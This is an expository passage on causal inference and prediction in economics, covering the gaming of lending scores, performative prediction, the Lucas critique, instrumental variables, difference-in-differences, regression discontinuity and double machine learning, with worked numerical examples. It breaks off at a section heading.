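Disclosing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3 percent higher than the secret standard rule's and about 11 percent higher than that of its own secret version. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income to begin with.

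When the formula was secret, the standard rule's error was only 3 percent higher than in the weeks without incentives. Participants wanted to game the rule but often guessed wrong about how. Secrecy can therefore preserve a pattern for a while, though the fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows that this protection may fail suddenly. Secrecy also prevents applicants from finding out how a lender judges them.

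People who change their behavior to get a loan are not always gaming the model. Paying off other debts may make them more likely to repay, though sending fewer texts does not. A rule based on causes of repayment should stay more accurate when people respond to it than one based on signs of repayment, because changing a cause also changes the likelihood of repayment. One way to look for such causes is to choose predictors whose relationship to repayment stays stable across different settings.

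### Does retraining solve the problem?

Firms commonly deal with shifting patterns by retraining their models on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where this never works, using settings chosen to make the damage from gaming large. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but it returned to about 4,200 in the next round, and the rule was still switching back and forth after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had a much higher error on its training data, 7.3, but its error in use was only 6.9.

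In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Gaming is a special case, but a prediction can also change outcomes when nobody is trying to manipulate it. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

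In a simple example, a lender's borrowers default with probability p = 0.05 + 0.5r, where r is the interest rate. The lender doesn't know this formula. It sets the interest rate by adding two percentage points to its predicted default rate. It starts by predicting 5 percent, and after each round of loans it replaces its prediction with the default rate it has just observed.

| Round | Predicted default | Interest rate | Actual default |
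|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 10.25% |
| 3 | 10.25% | 12.25% | 11.125% |
| Limit | 12% | 14% | 12% |

The gap between the prediction and 12 percent halves in each round. Eventually the lender predicts 12 percent, charges 14 percent and sees 12 percent of borrowers default. The prediction is accurate, but the interest rate causes 7 of those 12 percentage points.

Perdomo and colleagues describe this situation using a model's parameters θ and the data D(θ) that result from using the model. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution of the data under the intervention of setting the parameters to θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data it produces itself. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged, as in the last row of the table. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest possible performative risk,

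PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the prediction error on a case Z. Finding the optimum means testing each model on the data that it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

Retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the least the error function ℓ curves around its minimum, and β is the most the slope of ℓ can change as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is dropped. If the lender uses half the squared error as ℓ, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so retraining converges. If each extra point of interest instead raised defaults by 1.2 points, the predictions would climb every round until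 the lender expected everyone to default.

Some predictions become false because people act on them. If an app warns of a traffic jam and every driver avoids that road, the road will be clear. A model retrained on that day's traffic will predict a clear road, drivers will return, and the jam will reappear. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar, simple mathematical example in which retraining alternates forever between two wrong predictions and no stable model exists.

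Even when retraining converges, the resulting model can be far from optimal, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out. The paper develops methods for minimising performative risk directly, but the lending example shows that this can also be the wrong aim. With squared error, the performative risk is 0.06 + 0.38p, where p is now the predicted default rate, so the optimal prediction is zero. The lender would then charge 2 percent, and 6 percent of borrowers would default. The prediction would be wrong, but the average squared error would fall from 0.106 to 0.06, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. If defaulters repaid nothing, the lender would lose money on every round of loans.

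To choose a rate, the lender needs to know what defaults cost and how the rate affects the number of defaults. If defaulters repay nothing, the lender earns about 0.3 per 100 lent at 14 percent and loses about 2.1 at 7 percent, so it can't cut the rate much. If it recovers half of what defaulters owe, it makes a profit at either rate, and could charge less and cause fewer defaults. The prediction that 12 percent of borrowers will default at the higher rate is equally accurate in both cases.

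The lender could estimate the effect of its rate from its own records. Between the first two rounds, the rate rose by 3.5 points and defaults by 1.75, which gives the correct slope of 0.5. This works only if everything else, such as the economy and the mix of applicants, stayed the same. Randomising the rate would remove that doubt. A lender that keeps only its latest data discards this evidence, and once its rate has settled at 14 percent, new loans provide no more.

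### Modelling the response

Economists' usual answer to the Lucas critique is a structural model, which describes the decisions behind a pattern and tries to separate what a policy will change from what it won't. In Lucas's model of suppliers, expected inflation changes with policy, but suppliers' willingness to produce more now and less later should be fairly stable. In the Kenyan study, the part assumed to be stable is how hard each behaviour is to change. If that assumption holds, the researchers can predict how people will respond to an untried rule.

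The Kenyan experiment offers an unusually direct test of the structural model. The model predicted that disclosure would increase the error of the robust rules by 9.8 percent relative to a standard rule without disclosure, and the actual increase was 9.3 percent. For the standard rules, it predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. The model correctly predicted which kind of rule would do better, but it greatly overestimated how much gaming would harm the standard rules.

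Lucas thought people's responses would be predictable only if they and the economist understood the policy in the same way. He therefore favoured comparing announced rules rather than trying to predict the effects of improvised decisions. Perdomo and colleagues also rely on a similar kind of stability, assuming that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption can fail while people are still learning how a rule works.

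### When AI agents do the trading

AI agents could make both kinds of stability harder to rely on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Markus Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, describes a possible future of "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents would learn how people think and respond, while people might be unable to understand or anticipate the agents. Prices could then become harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage in dealing with markets.

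If that happened, a relationship estimated from human traders could fail without any change in policy, because different decision-makers would be responding to that policy. Economists would also find it harder to build a structural model of agents whose reasoning they couldn't interpret. Brunnermeier calls the policy proposals speculative, says the paper deliberately focuses on extreme scenarios, and thinks AI's benefits in finance probably outweigh these risks.

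Many traders might rely on the same few models, and a panel in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) considered whether this could cause new forms of herding. Past data on how prices react to news come from traders who often disagreed, so some of their trades cancelled out. If most traders used similar models, the same news could move prices further than it did in the past. AI agents could also make scores easier to game. Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it was for people to change their own phone use, and those estimates would no longer apply if software could make the calls and send the texts.

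Lucas and Brunnermeier both favour clear policy rules, but they disagree about openness. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must be open with them. In Brunnermeier's scenario, a central bank would have reason to reveal less, because AI agents could use what it disclosed to predict its actions while remaining unpredictable themselves. Deliberately vague statements would no longer hide much from these agents, so a bank that wanted to be unpredictable would have to randomise.

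## What must be assumed to learn an effect without an experiment?

A lender can set some of its interest rates at random, but most economic records come from people who chose a price, a loan or a course for their own reasons. To learn an effect from such records, an analyst has to make assumptions that no number of records can confirm.

### Two worlds with the same records

Of 100 jobseekers, 50 enrol in a training scheme, and half of them find work. Half of the 50 who stay away also find work. In one world that fits these records, the training is useless. The same 50 people would find work whatever anyone did, and they are no more likely to enrol than the rest. Another world fits the records just as well, but contains four groups of 25 people:

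| Group | Enrols? | Finds work if trained? | Finds work if untrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Groups A and D enrol, and 25 of those 50 people find work. Groups B and C don't enrol, and 25 of those 50 also find work. Yet 75 people would find work if everyone took the training, compared with 50 if nobody did. The training helps only group B, which doesn't enrol. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with a medical treatment in place of the training.

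Causal models that generate the same distribution of records are called observationally equivalent, and collecting more records cannot distinguish them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every causal model, there is an observationally equivalent model that implies a different effect for some action. If the recorded quantities are related, one can build this other model by assuming that a single hidden factor determines all of them and that none affects any other.

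The causal hierarchy theorem also shows that even perfect experimental data almost never determine what would have happened to a particular person under a different choice. If half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have survived.

To learn an effect without an experiment, an analyst must rule out some models in advance. Stith and colleagues define identification relative to the set of models that could be true. The data identify an effect if all the models in the set that generate the same records also imply the same effect. For example, suppose the analyst knows that jobseekers enrolled in training as if at random. This excludes the world with four groups, where those who enrol include everyone who would stay jobless even after training. In every remaining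 world that fits the records, the average effect is zero.

### Comparing like with like

Imbens considers adjustment for measured characteristics probably the most important approach in practice. It needs three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same measured characteristics X, the treatment T is independent of the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0).
- Overlap: 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1, so that every kind of person has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it.
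- No interference: one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.

If they hold, and the treatment is one well-defined thing, the back-door formula gives the average outcome under an intervention:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σₓ E[Y | T = t, X = x] × P(X = x)

In the invented hotel, X is the type of night, busy or quiet. Half of all nights are busy, so at a price of 200 the formula gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0 = 35 rooms. The formula corrects only the weights in the misleading model, which got 63 rooms by weighting the same 70 and 0 by 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of busy and quiet nights among those priced at 200.

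If the manager had never charged 200 on a quiet night, overlap would have failed and there would be no average to put in the formula. A predictive model would still produce a number for such a night by extrapolating from other nights. Analysts can look for this problem by counting cases, but they can't check unconfoundedness that way because it concerns outcomes that nobody saw. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a training programme that attracts motivated people, who would have done better at finding work anyway. If the records omit motivation, the programme's estimated effect will include the effect of motivation. Machine learning can estimate the averages in the formula when X has hundreds of entries, but it can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded.

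The formula is named after back-door paths in causal graphs, which connect the treatment to the outcome but start with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The variables in X are sufficient if they block every such path and none of them is a consequence of the treatment. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path, in which case it opens the path. An analyst therefore doesn't always need to record the confounder itself. If motivation affects enrolment only through a score that caseworkers write down, adjusting for the score is enough.

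### Adjusting for the wrong things

Adjusting for every available variable can make an estimate worse, even though omitting a confounder causes bias. Economists call the harmful variables bad controls, and *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) collects examples. A standard textbook rule, from Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, is to adjust for variables that were fixed before the treatment and leave out any that the treatment could have changed.

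The rule prevents some common mistakes. If training raises pay by moving people into better occupations, comparing trained and untrained people in the same occupation removes part of the effect from the estimate. Worse, such a comparison can create a false effect. Babies whose mothers smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. A plausible explanation, given by Cinelli and colleagues, is that smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so a very light baby whose mother doesn't smoke must have some other problem, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous.

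But the rule isn't enough, because adjusting for something fixed before the treatment can also add bias. Suppose a hotel chain's head office tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the price at each hotel. The local manager then charges more if demand is strong, but nobody records demand. Each extra 1 on the price actually loses one booking, and strong demand adds 20 bookings. The four cases below are equally common.

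| Coin | Demand | Price | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Strong | 120 | 50 |
| Heads | Weak | 100 | 50 |
| Tails | Strong | 100 | 70 |
| Tails | Weak | 80 | 70 |

A straight line fitted to these cases shows a loss of only half a booking for each extra 1 in price. Adjusting for the coin makes the estimate worse, a problem called bias amplification. Among hotels that got heads, bookings are 50 at either price, and among those that got tails they are 70 at either price, so price seems to have no effect. The coin provided the only variation in price that was unrelated to demand, and adjusting for it removes that variation.

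### Instrumental variables

The right way to use the coin is to compare its two sides. Hotels with heads charge 110 on average and get 50 bookings, while hotels with tails charge 90 and get 70. A price difference of 20 goes with a loss of 20 bookings, which gives the true effect of one booking for each extra 1. A variable used in this way is an instrument, Z, and the estimate is

effect = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(T, Z)

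For an instrument with only two values, the instrumental-variable estimate is the difference in average outcomes between those values divided by the difference in average treatment. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) lists the conditions. The instrument must move the treatment, be independent of the potential outcomes, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. The estimate usually depends most on the last condition, which economists call the exclusion restriction, because even assigning the instrument by coin toss doesn't guarantee it.

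When effects differ between people, an instrument measures the effect for only some of them. Suppose a government sends training vouchers to a randomly chosen half of jobseekers. Half of those with a voucher enrol, and so do 20 percent of those without. A year later, people who got a voucher earn 20,600 on average and the others earn 20,000. If a voucher discourages nobody from enrolling, 20 percent would enrol with or without one, and 50 percent wouldn't enrol even with one. The vouchers can't have changed these people's training, so the difference of 600 comes from the other 30 percent, the compliers, who enrol only if they get a voucher. Their average gain is 600 / 0.3 = 2,000, which economists call the local average treatment effect. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of training on the half who wouldn't enrol even with a voucher.

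The calculation fails if the voucher does anything besides encourage people to enrol. Suppose it also reminds people to look for work, and this accounts for 150 of the 600. The true gain from training is then 450 / 0.3 = 1,500. The estimate is too high by 500, because the formula divides the extra 150 by 0.3. If vouchers had raised enrolment by only 3 percentage points, the same reminder would have added 5,000 to the estimate.

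It also fails if a voucher puts some people off enrolling. Suppose 40 percent of jobseekers enrol only with a voucher and gain 1,000 each, while 10 percent enrol only without one and gain 5,000 each. The estimate is (400 − 500) / 0.3, or about −333, even though training helps everyone. The assumption that nobody responds in this opposite way is called monotonicity.

Both problems arise in research on what education adds to earnings. The economist David Card used distance to the nearest college as an instrument for years of education. Imbens reports concerns about the exclusion restriction, which would fail if, for example, living near a college also gave people access to better-paid jobs. Monotonicity is doubtful when the nearest college offers only two-year courses, because it might attract some people who would otherwise have studied longer elsewhere.

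### Difference-in-differences

A government often introduces a policy in one place and not in another. Suppose one region starts a wage subsidy and its employment rate rises from 60 to 63 percent, while the rate in a region without the subsidy rises from 65 to 67 percent. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (63 − 60) − (67 − 65) = 1 percentage point

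The regions can start at different levels. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that employment in the subsidised region would also have risen by 2 points without the subsidy. If this holds, the method gives the average effect on those treated. Analysts can check whether the regions moved together before the subsidy, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

Parallel trends often fail because people seek help when things are going badly. Suppose trainees normally earn 20,000 but enrolled after a bad year in which they earned 14,000. A year later they earn 20,000 again, as they would have without the training. If the comparison group's earnings rose by 1,000 over the same period, the estimated effect of the course is a gain of 5,000, even though it had no effect. Labour economists call the temporary fall in earnings before training Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley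 Ashenfelter.

The answer can also depend on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. If sales rise from 100 to 115 at a shop with a new loyalty scheme and from 200 to 220 at a comparison shop, the scheme seems to have reduced sales by 5. But in percentage terms it seems to have helped, because sales grew by 15 percent at the shop with the scheme and 10 percent at the comparison shop. When the shops differ in size, their trends without the scheme generally can't be parallel in both senses, so the analyst has to decide which is more plausible.

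### Regression discontinuity

Fixed thresholds create another kind of comparison. Suppose a bank lends to every small firm with a credit score of at least 600 and to no others. Adjusting for the score is impossible because overlap fails completely: every firm with a score of 620 has a loan and no firm with a score of 580 does. A regression discontinuity design compares firms on either side of the threshold c:

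effect = lim E[Y | score = s] as s falls to c − lim E[Y | score = s] as s rises to c

If annual sales average 108,000 just above the threshold and 100,000 just below it, the loan adds 8,000. This estimate relies on smoothness instead of overlap. Without loans, average sales would have to change gradually with the score, with no jump at 600.

The firms compared have to score close to the threshold. If sales also rise by 100 with each extra point of the score, then comparing all firms between 600 and 650 with all those between 550 and 600 gives 13,000, because their scores differ by 50 points on average. The estimate of 8,000 applies only to firms that score about 600, so the bank can't learn from it what a loan would do for a firm that scores 450.

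If loan officers can overrule the score, the threshold works as an instrument. Suppose the share of firms with loans jumps from 10 to 90 percent at a score of 600. The effect is then 8,000 / 0.8 = 10,000 for firms near the threshold whose loan depends on which side of it they fall on.

The design usually fails because firms manipulate their scores. If the best-run firms learn the rule and tidy up their accounts to reach 600, firms just above the threshold will differ from those just below it in more than their loans. Imbens describes a check, devised by the economist Justin McCrary, for a jump in the number of cases at the threshold. For example, 80 firms between 590 and 599 but 120 between 600 and 609 would be a warning sign. The design also fails if something else changes at the same score, such as when suppliers also use 600 as their cutoff for trade credit.

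### When helping one person harms another

All these methods, in their usual form, assume no interference. This assumption is often false in markets, because people compete for the same jobs and firms compete for the same customers. If the wage subsidy only moved jobs from one region to the other, raising employment by 1 point in the first and lowering it by 1 point in the second, the difference-in-differences estimate would be a gain of 2 points, even though the policy created no jobs.

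Randomising individuals doesn't solve this, as Crépon, Duflo and colleagues showed in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). They studied intensive job-placement help for young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets. They first randomly assigned each market the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer.

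After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work than people in the same areas who weren't offered it. An ordinary experiment would have measured only this difference. But according to the research centre J-PAL, the people who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have found long-term work than jobseekers in areas without the programme. So compared with having no programme, an offer of help raised the chance of finding long-term work by only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

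Only 35 percent of those offered help took it up. Dividing the 2.5-point advantage by 0.35 suggests that the help made participants about 7 percentage points more likely to find long-term work than similar people nearby who went without. If everyone who went without lost 2.1 points, about 5 of those 7 points were a real gain for participants, and the rest reflected the losses of others. J-PAL reports that the 2.5-point advantage had disappeared by twelve months. Crépon and colleagues found that displacement was worst in weak labour markets and where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

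The researchers could measure displacement only because they varied the share of people who were offered help in each market. They still had to assume that jobseekers in one market did not take jobs from those in the next, but this is a weaker assumption about interference.

### Designs, graphs and economic theory

Researchers disagree about where the assumptions should come from. Most empirical economists look for a design, such as a lottery or a threshold, that needs only a few well-understood assumptions. Imbens defends this approach by pointing out that the hard part of drawing a causal graph is justifying the arrows one leaves out. In social science, almost anything that could affect an outcome probably does. A voucher lottery justifies leaving out many arrows at once, because no characteristic of a jobseeker can influence the draw. Imbens adds that graphs don't naturally express monotonicity,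 which the voucher calculation requires.

Pearl replies that unconfoundedness is a statement about outcomes nobody sees, and that "no mortal can apply this condition" even to simple problems, let alone to ones with dozens of variables. A graph replaces this condition with separate claims about what causes what, which subject experts can dispute one at a time. Wang and colleagues also observe that researchers who work with potential outcomes sometimes assume independence without giving a substantive reason.

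Researchers can also use graphs to find options that a fixed list of designs would miss. Suppose an unrecorded gene affects both smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene doesn't affect tar, researchers can still work out the effect of smoking. They estimate how smoking changes tar, then how tar changes cancer among people who smoke equally, and combine the two. This is called the front-door criterion. Imbens finds it interesting but rare in economics, and notes that no experimental design can guarantee that tar and cancer have no unrecorded common cause.

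The two sides have argued at length over whether adjusting for seat-belt use might bias an estimate of smoking's effect on lung cancer. In Pearl's graph, people's attitudes to social norms affect both smoking and seat-belt use, while their attitudes to health and safety affect both seat-belt use and cancer. Seat-belt use is then a collider, and adjusting for it creates bias where there was none, even if people formed the habit before they smoked. Economists call this M-bias, after the shape of the graph. Imbens objects that attitudes to health surely affect smoking too. With that arrow added, the estimate is biased with or without the adjustment, and the graph doesn't show which bias is worse. Imbens seems right that cases like Pearl's, where adjusting introduces bias into an unbiased estimate, are unusual in practice. But the graph made it easy to see that the disagreement is about one specific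 arrow.

Pearl and Imbens also disagree about which questions make sense. Pearl holds that obesity has a well-defined effect on mortality regardless of how someone became obese. Imbens replies that diet, exercise and surgery may have different effects, and that policymakers need to know what they are. Imbens has the better argument for economic decisions, since a decision-maker always has to choose a particular action.

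Other economists start from structural models of how people and firms behave. Their best argument is that designs measure how past policies affected the people whose behavior those policies changed, while governments often want to know about a new policy. Suppose buyers want 120 − p units of a product at price p, and sellers offer 20 + p. The market settles at a price of 50, with 70 units sold. If the government taxes sellers 20 per unit, they will offer 20 + (p − 20) = p units, so the price will rise to 60 and sales will fall to 60. An economist can predict this without having seen such a tax, but needs to know both the supply and demand curves. Records of prices and quantities show only where the curves crossed. Tracing the demand curve requires something that shifts supply alone, such as a change in sellers' costs, and tracing the supply curve requires something that shifts demand alone.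 Causal graphs without loops are also awkward here, because price and quantity are determined together.

The prediction also depends on sellers treating a tax like any other cost, and on the curves keeping their shape at prices nobody has observed. More detailed models generally need more assumptions. Wang and colleagues count them for a simple case with one confounder, one treatment and one outcome, each either yes or no. Describing all the potential outcomes without restrictions takes 127 numbers. Assuming unconfoundedness reduces this to 123, which is enough to identify the average effect if overlap holds. Assuming a system of structural equations with independent errors reduces it to 19. Identifying the average effect doesn't require these 104 additional restrictions, and even a randomised experiment couldn't test most of them.

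The decision determines which assumptions are worth making. A government that plans to send the same vouchers to similar jobseekers can rely on the voucher experiment, provided the scheme is too small to displace other workers. If it plans to make training compulsory, it also needs to know how training would affect the half who wouldn't enrol even with a voucher. The experiment has no data on that effect, so any estimate has to come from a theory of why they stay away.

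## How does machine learning estimate causal effects?

An analyst who accepts unconfoundedness can use the back-door formula, but it requires the average outcome, with and without treatment, for every combination of characteristics. There are usually too many combinations to estimate each average directly. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a study of 656 American households in which eight background characteristics form 3,072 combinations, so most contain no household.

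Economists have traditionally filled such gaps by assuming a formula, often a straight line, which can bias the estimate if the true relation is curved. Machine learning can find the shape of the relation from the data, but the analyst must still assume unconfoundedness. Even when that assumption holds, the obvious way of using machine learning gives a wrong estimate.

### Why the treatment's coefficient is biased

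A hypothetical hotel records web searches, flight arrivals and hundreds of other signals, which together show whether demand is strong or weak on a given night. Its average price is 100. The manager charges 10 more when demand is strong and 10 less when it is weak, then adds or subtracts another 10 for reasons unrelated to demand. Each increase of 1 in the price loses the hotel one booking. The four cases below are equally common.

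| Demand | Price | Rooms sold |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 120 | 70 |
| Strong | 100 | 90 |
| Weak | 100 | 30 |
| Weak | 80 | 50 |

When a straight line is fitted to price alone, predicted bookings rise by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in price. An analyst might correct this by training a regularised model, such as LASSO, on the price and all the signals, and reading off the price coefficient. But regularisation shrinks coefficients to avoid fitting noise. At a given price, strong demand adds 30 bookings and weak demand removes 30. If the model shrinks that 30 to 24, the price coefficient absorbs part of the missing 6, because high prices go with strong demand. The best-fitting price coefficient is then −0.7 instead of −1.

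The model still predicts well, with no error on half the nights and an error of 6 rooms on the rest. This is accurate enough for scheduling cleaners, but an owner who used it to set prices would underestimate the lost bookings by 30 percent.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, call this regularisation bias. They write the outcome and the treatment as

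Y = θT + g(X) + U  and  T = m(X) + V

where θ is the effect, g(X) is what the characteristics contribute to the outcome, m(X) is the treatment they predict, and U and V are what remains. If the model learns ĝ instead of g, the error in its estimate of θ is roughly

E[m(X) × (g(X) − ĝ(X))] / E[T²]

With prices measured from their average, this is 10 × 6 / 200 = 0.3 for the hotel. More data would reduce the error in ĝ, but flexible methods usually learn g so slowly that the bias shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, and the analyst's confidence interval narrows around a wrong value. The penalty can also shrink the treatment's own coefficient or drop the treatment from the model.

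### Double machine learning

Double machine learning avoids most of this bias by also predicting the treatment. It has four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into several parts, often five or ten.
2. For each part, use the other parts to train one model that predicts the outcome from the characteristics, and another that predicts the treatment from them.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to get residuals.
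4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

At the hotel, perfect models would predict 80 rooms and a price of 110 when demand is strong, and 40 rooms and a price of 90 when it is weak. Every price residual would be either 10, with a rooms residual of −10, or −10, with a rooms residual of 10, so the slope would be −1. Suppose regularisation pulls both models' predictions a fifth of the way towards the averages of 60 rooms and a price of 100.

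| Demand and price | Price residual | Rooms residual |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, 120 | 12 | −6 |
| Strong, 100 | −8 | 14 |
| Weak, 100 | 8 | −14 |
| Weak, 80 | −12 | 6 |

The slope is now −0.88, so the error is 0.12 instead of 0.3. If the models shrank their predictions by only a tenth, this error would fall to 0.03, while the ordinary coefficient's error would fall only to 0.15.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let a(X) be the error in the predicted outcome and b(X) the error in the predicted treatment. The residuals are then θV + U − a(X) and V − b(X). Because U and V average zero whatever the characteristics, every term that contains just one prediction error averages out when the residuals are multiplied together. With plenty of data, this leaves

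estimate − θ = (E[a(X)b(X)] − θE[b(X)²]) / (E[V²] + E[b(X)²])

Each term in the numerator is a product of two errors, so halving both errors cuts the bias to about a quarter. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, their product shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 records these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, so the models can be far less precise than the final estimate. The analyst can then calculate standard errors as if the predictions were exact.

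Training on the other parts of the data, as in step 2, is called cross-fitting. Without it, a flexible model partly memorises the cases it is used on, so its errors depend on the noise in those cases and no longer average out. Ahrens and colleagues demonstrate this problem by simulating an instrumental variable design with 1,000 cases, a true effect of zero, and 200 possible instruments, only six of which affected the treatment. Without cross-fitting, a tree-based model predicted the treatment so closely that it reproduced the confounded variation the instruments were meant to remove. The estimates averaged 0.37, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals from 1,000 runs contained zero. With cross-fitting, the estimates averaged −0.02, and 95.9 percent of the intervals contained zero.

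Neither safeguard helps with a missing confounder. Suppose the manager's final price adjustment of 10 was a response to unrecorded phone enquiries, which brought 5 extra bookings when the price went up and 5 fewer when it went down. Even with perfect predictions, the rooms residual would be −5 for each price residual of 10. The double machine learning estimate would be −0.5, half the true size, and more records would make it look more certain without correcting it.

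### A yes-or-no treatment

When people either get a treatment or don't, analysts usually calculate a doubly robust score for each person:

ψ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T(Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

Here μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and e(X) is the propensity score, the predicted probability of treatment. The average of ψ estimates the average effect. The first two terms are the effect predicted by the outcome models, and the remaining terms correct that prediction using each person's actual outcome.

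For example, a quarter of a group of jobseekers enrol in training. The trained earn 22,000 on average and the untrained earn 20,000. The outcome model correctly predicts 20,000 for the untrained but only 21,000 for the trained, so it implies an effect of 1,000. The trained quarter have an average residual of 1,000, which the score divides by 0.25. Averaged over the whole group, the correction is 0.25 × 1,000 / 0.25 = 1,000, which raises the estimate to the correct 2,000. If the outcome models were right, the residuals would average zero and a wrong propensity score would do no harm. If the outcome model predicted 21,000 and the propensity model also wrongly gave 0.5, the correction would be only 500 and the estimate 1,500, leaving an error of 500 that is again a product of the two models' errors.

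Ahrens and colleagues tested this score with data on 9,915 Americans, some of whom were eligible for a 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. They simulated eligibility and savings so that the true average effect was about $6,889. The average bias was $595 with the outcome models alone and $756 with inverse probability weighting, which uses only the propensity score. The doubly robust score with cross-fitting reduced the bias to $47, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 94.5 percent of the time.

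Real applications leave more room for error. The score divides by e(X), so when only 1 percent of some group gets the treatment, each treated person's residual is multiplied by 100. Estimates also depend on which prediction method the analyst picks. In a study of pay on an online job platform, with characteristics that included the text of job adverts, Ahrens and colleagues found that reasonable choices of method led to different economic conclusions. Estimates also vary with the random division of the data into parts. In the household study, five divisions gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486 for one effect of a hospital stay on medical spending. The researchers recommend repeating the division and reporting the median.

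### Effects that differ between people

A bank or employment office often needs conditional effects as well as the average. The simplest methods estimate them from ordinary predictions. The S-learner trains a single model on the characteristics and the treatment, predicts each person's outcome with T set to 1 and with T set to 0, and takes the difference. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces the idea partly to marketing, where analysts call it uplift modelling.

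The S-learner can work well when the effect is simple, but it treats T as one more feature, so a regularised model may give it little weight. The T-learner avoids this by training separate models on treated and untreated people and subtracting one prediction from the other. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, compared the two using TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. In simulations based on breast cancer records, with 1,000 patients and a true effect of about 10 percentage points, the S-learner was off by 3.6 points on average and the T-learner by 1.1.

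The T-learner has its own weakness. If one group is small, its model is noisy, and the noise shows up as differences in effects between people. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, proposed the X-learner, which is most useful in this situation. Suppose there are 200 trained jobseekers and 10,000 untrained ones. The X-learner first trains the same two models as the T-learner. If a trained person earns 23,000 and the well-supported model of untrained earnings predicts 21,500, it assigns that person an effect of 1,500. It does the reverse for untrained people, subtracting their actual earnings from what the other model predicts they would earn if trained. It then trains a model on each set of assigned effects and combines the two as

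e(x) × (effect learned from the untrained) + (1 − e(x)) × (effect learned from the trained)

Few people are trained, so e(x) is small and most of the weight goes to effects calculated with the better model. A related method, the DR-learner, fits a model to predict the doubly robust scores.

Causal forests are designed to find differences in effects between groups. A decision tree repeatedly splits people into groups, and an ordinary one uses the splits that best separate high outcomes from low ones. Suppose graduates earn 10,000 more than other jobseekers, while training adds 2,000 to the earnings of people under 30 and nothing for anyone older. An ordinary tree would split on education first, but a causal tree would split on age, because that split gives the largest difference in estimated effects. Within each final group, the estimated effect is the difference in average outcomes between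 treated and untreated people, and a forest averages these estimates over many trees grown on random subsamples.

Searching for the largest difference also turns up flukes. If training did nothing for anyone, a tree that tried a hundred splits would probably find one where training seemed to help one group more than the other, and estimating the effects from the same records would reproduce the fluke. "Honest" trees therefore choose the splits with one set of records and estimate the effects with another, where the fluke would recur only by chance. Each step then has fewer records, so the tree can miss real differences. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, also describe a version that chooses splits using data on who was treated but not on outcomes. They prove that honest forests give valid confidence intervals under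 certain conditions on how the trees grow, provided unconfoundedness and overlap hold. Ahrens and colleagues warn that such guarantees often don't cover software's default settings.

### From effects to a rule

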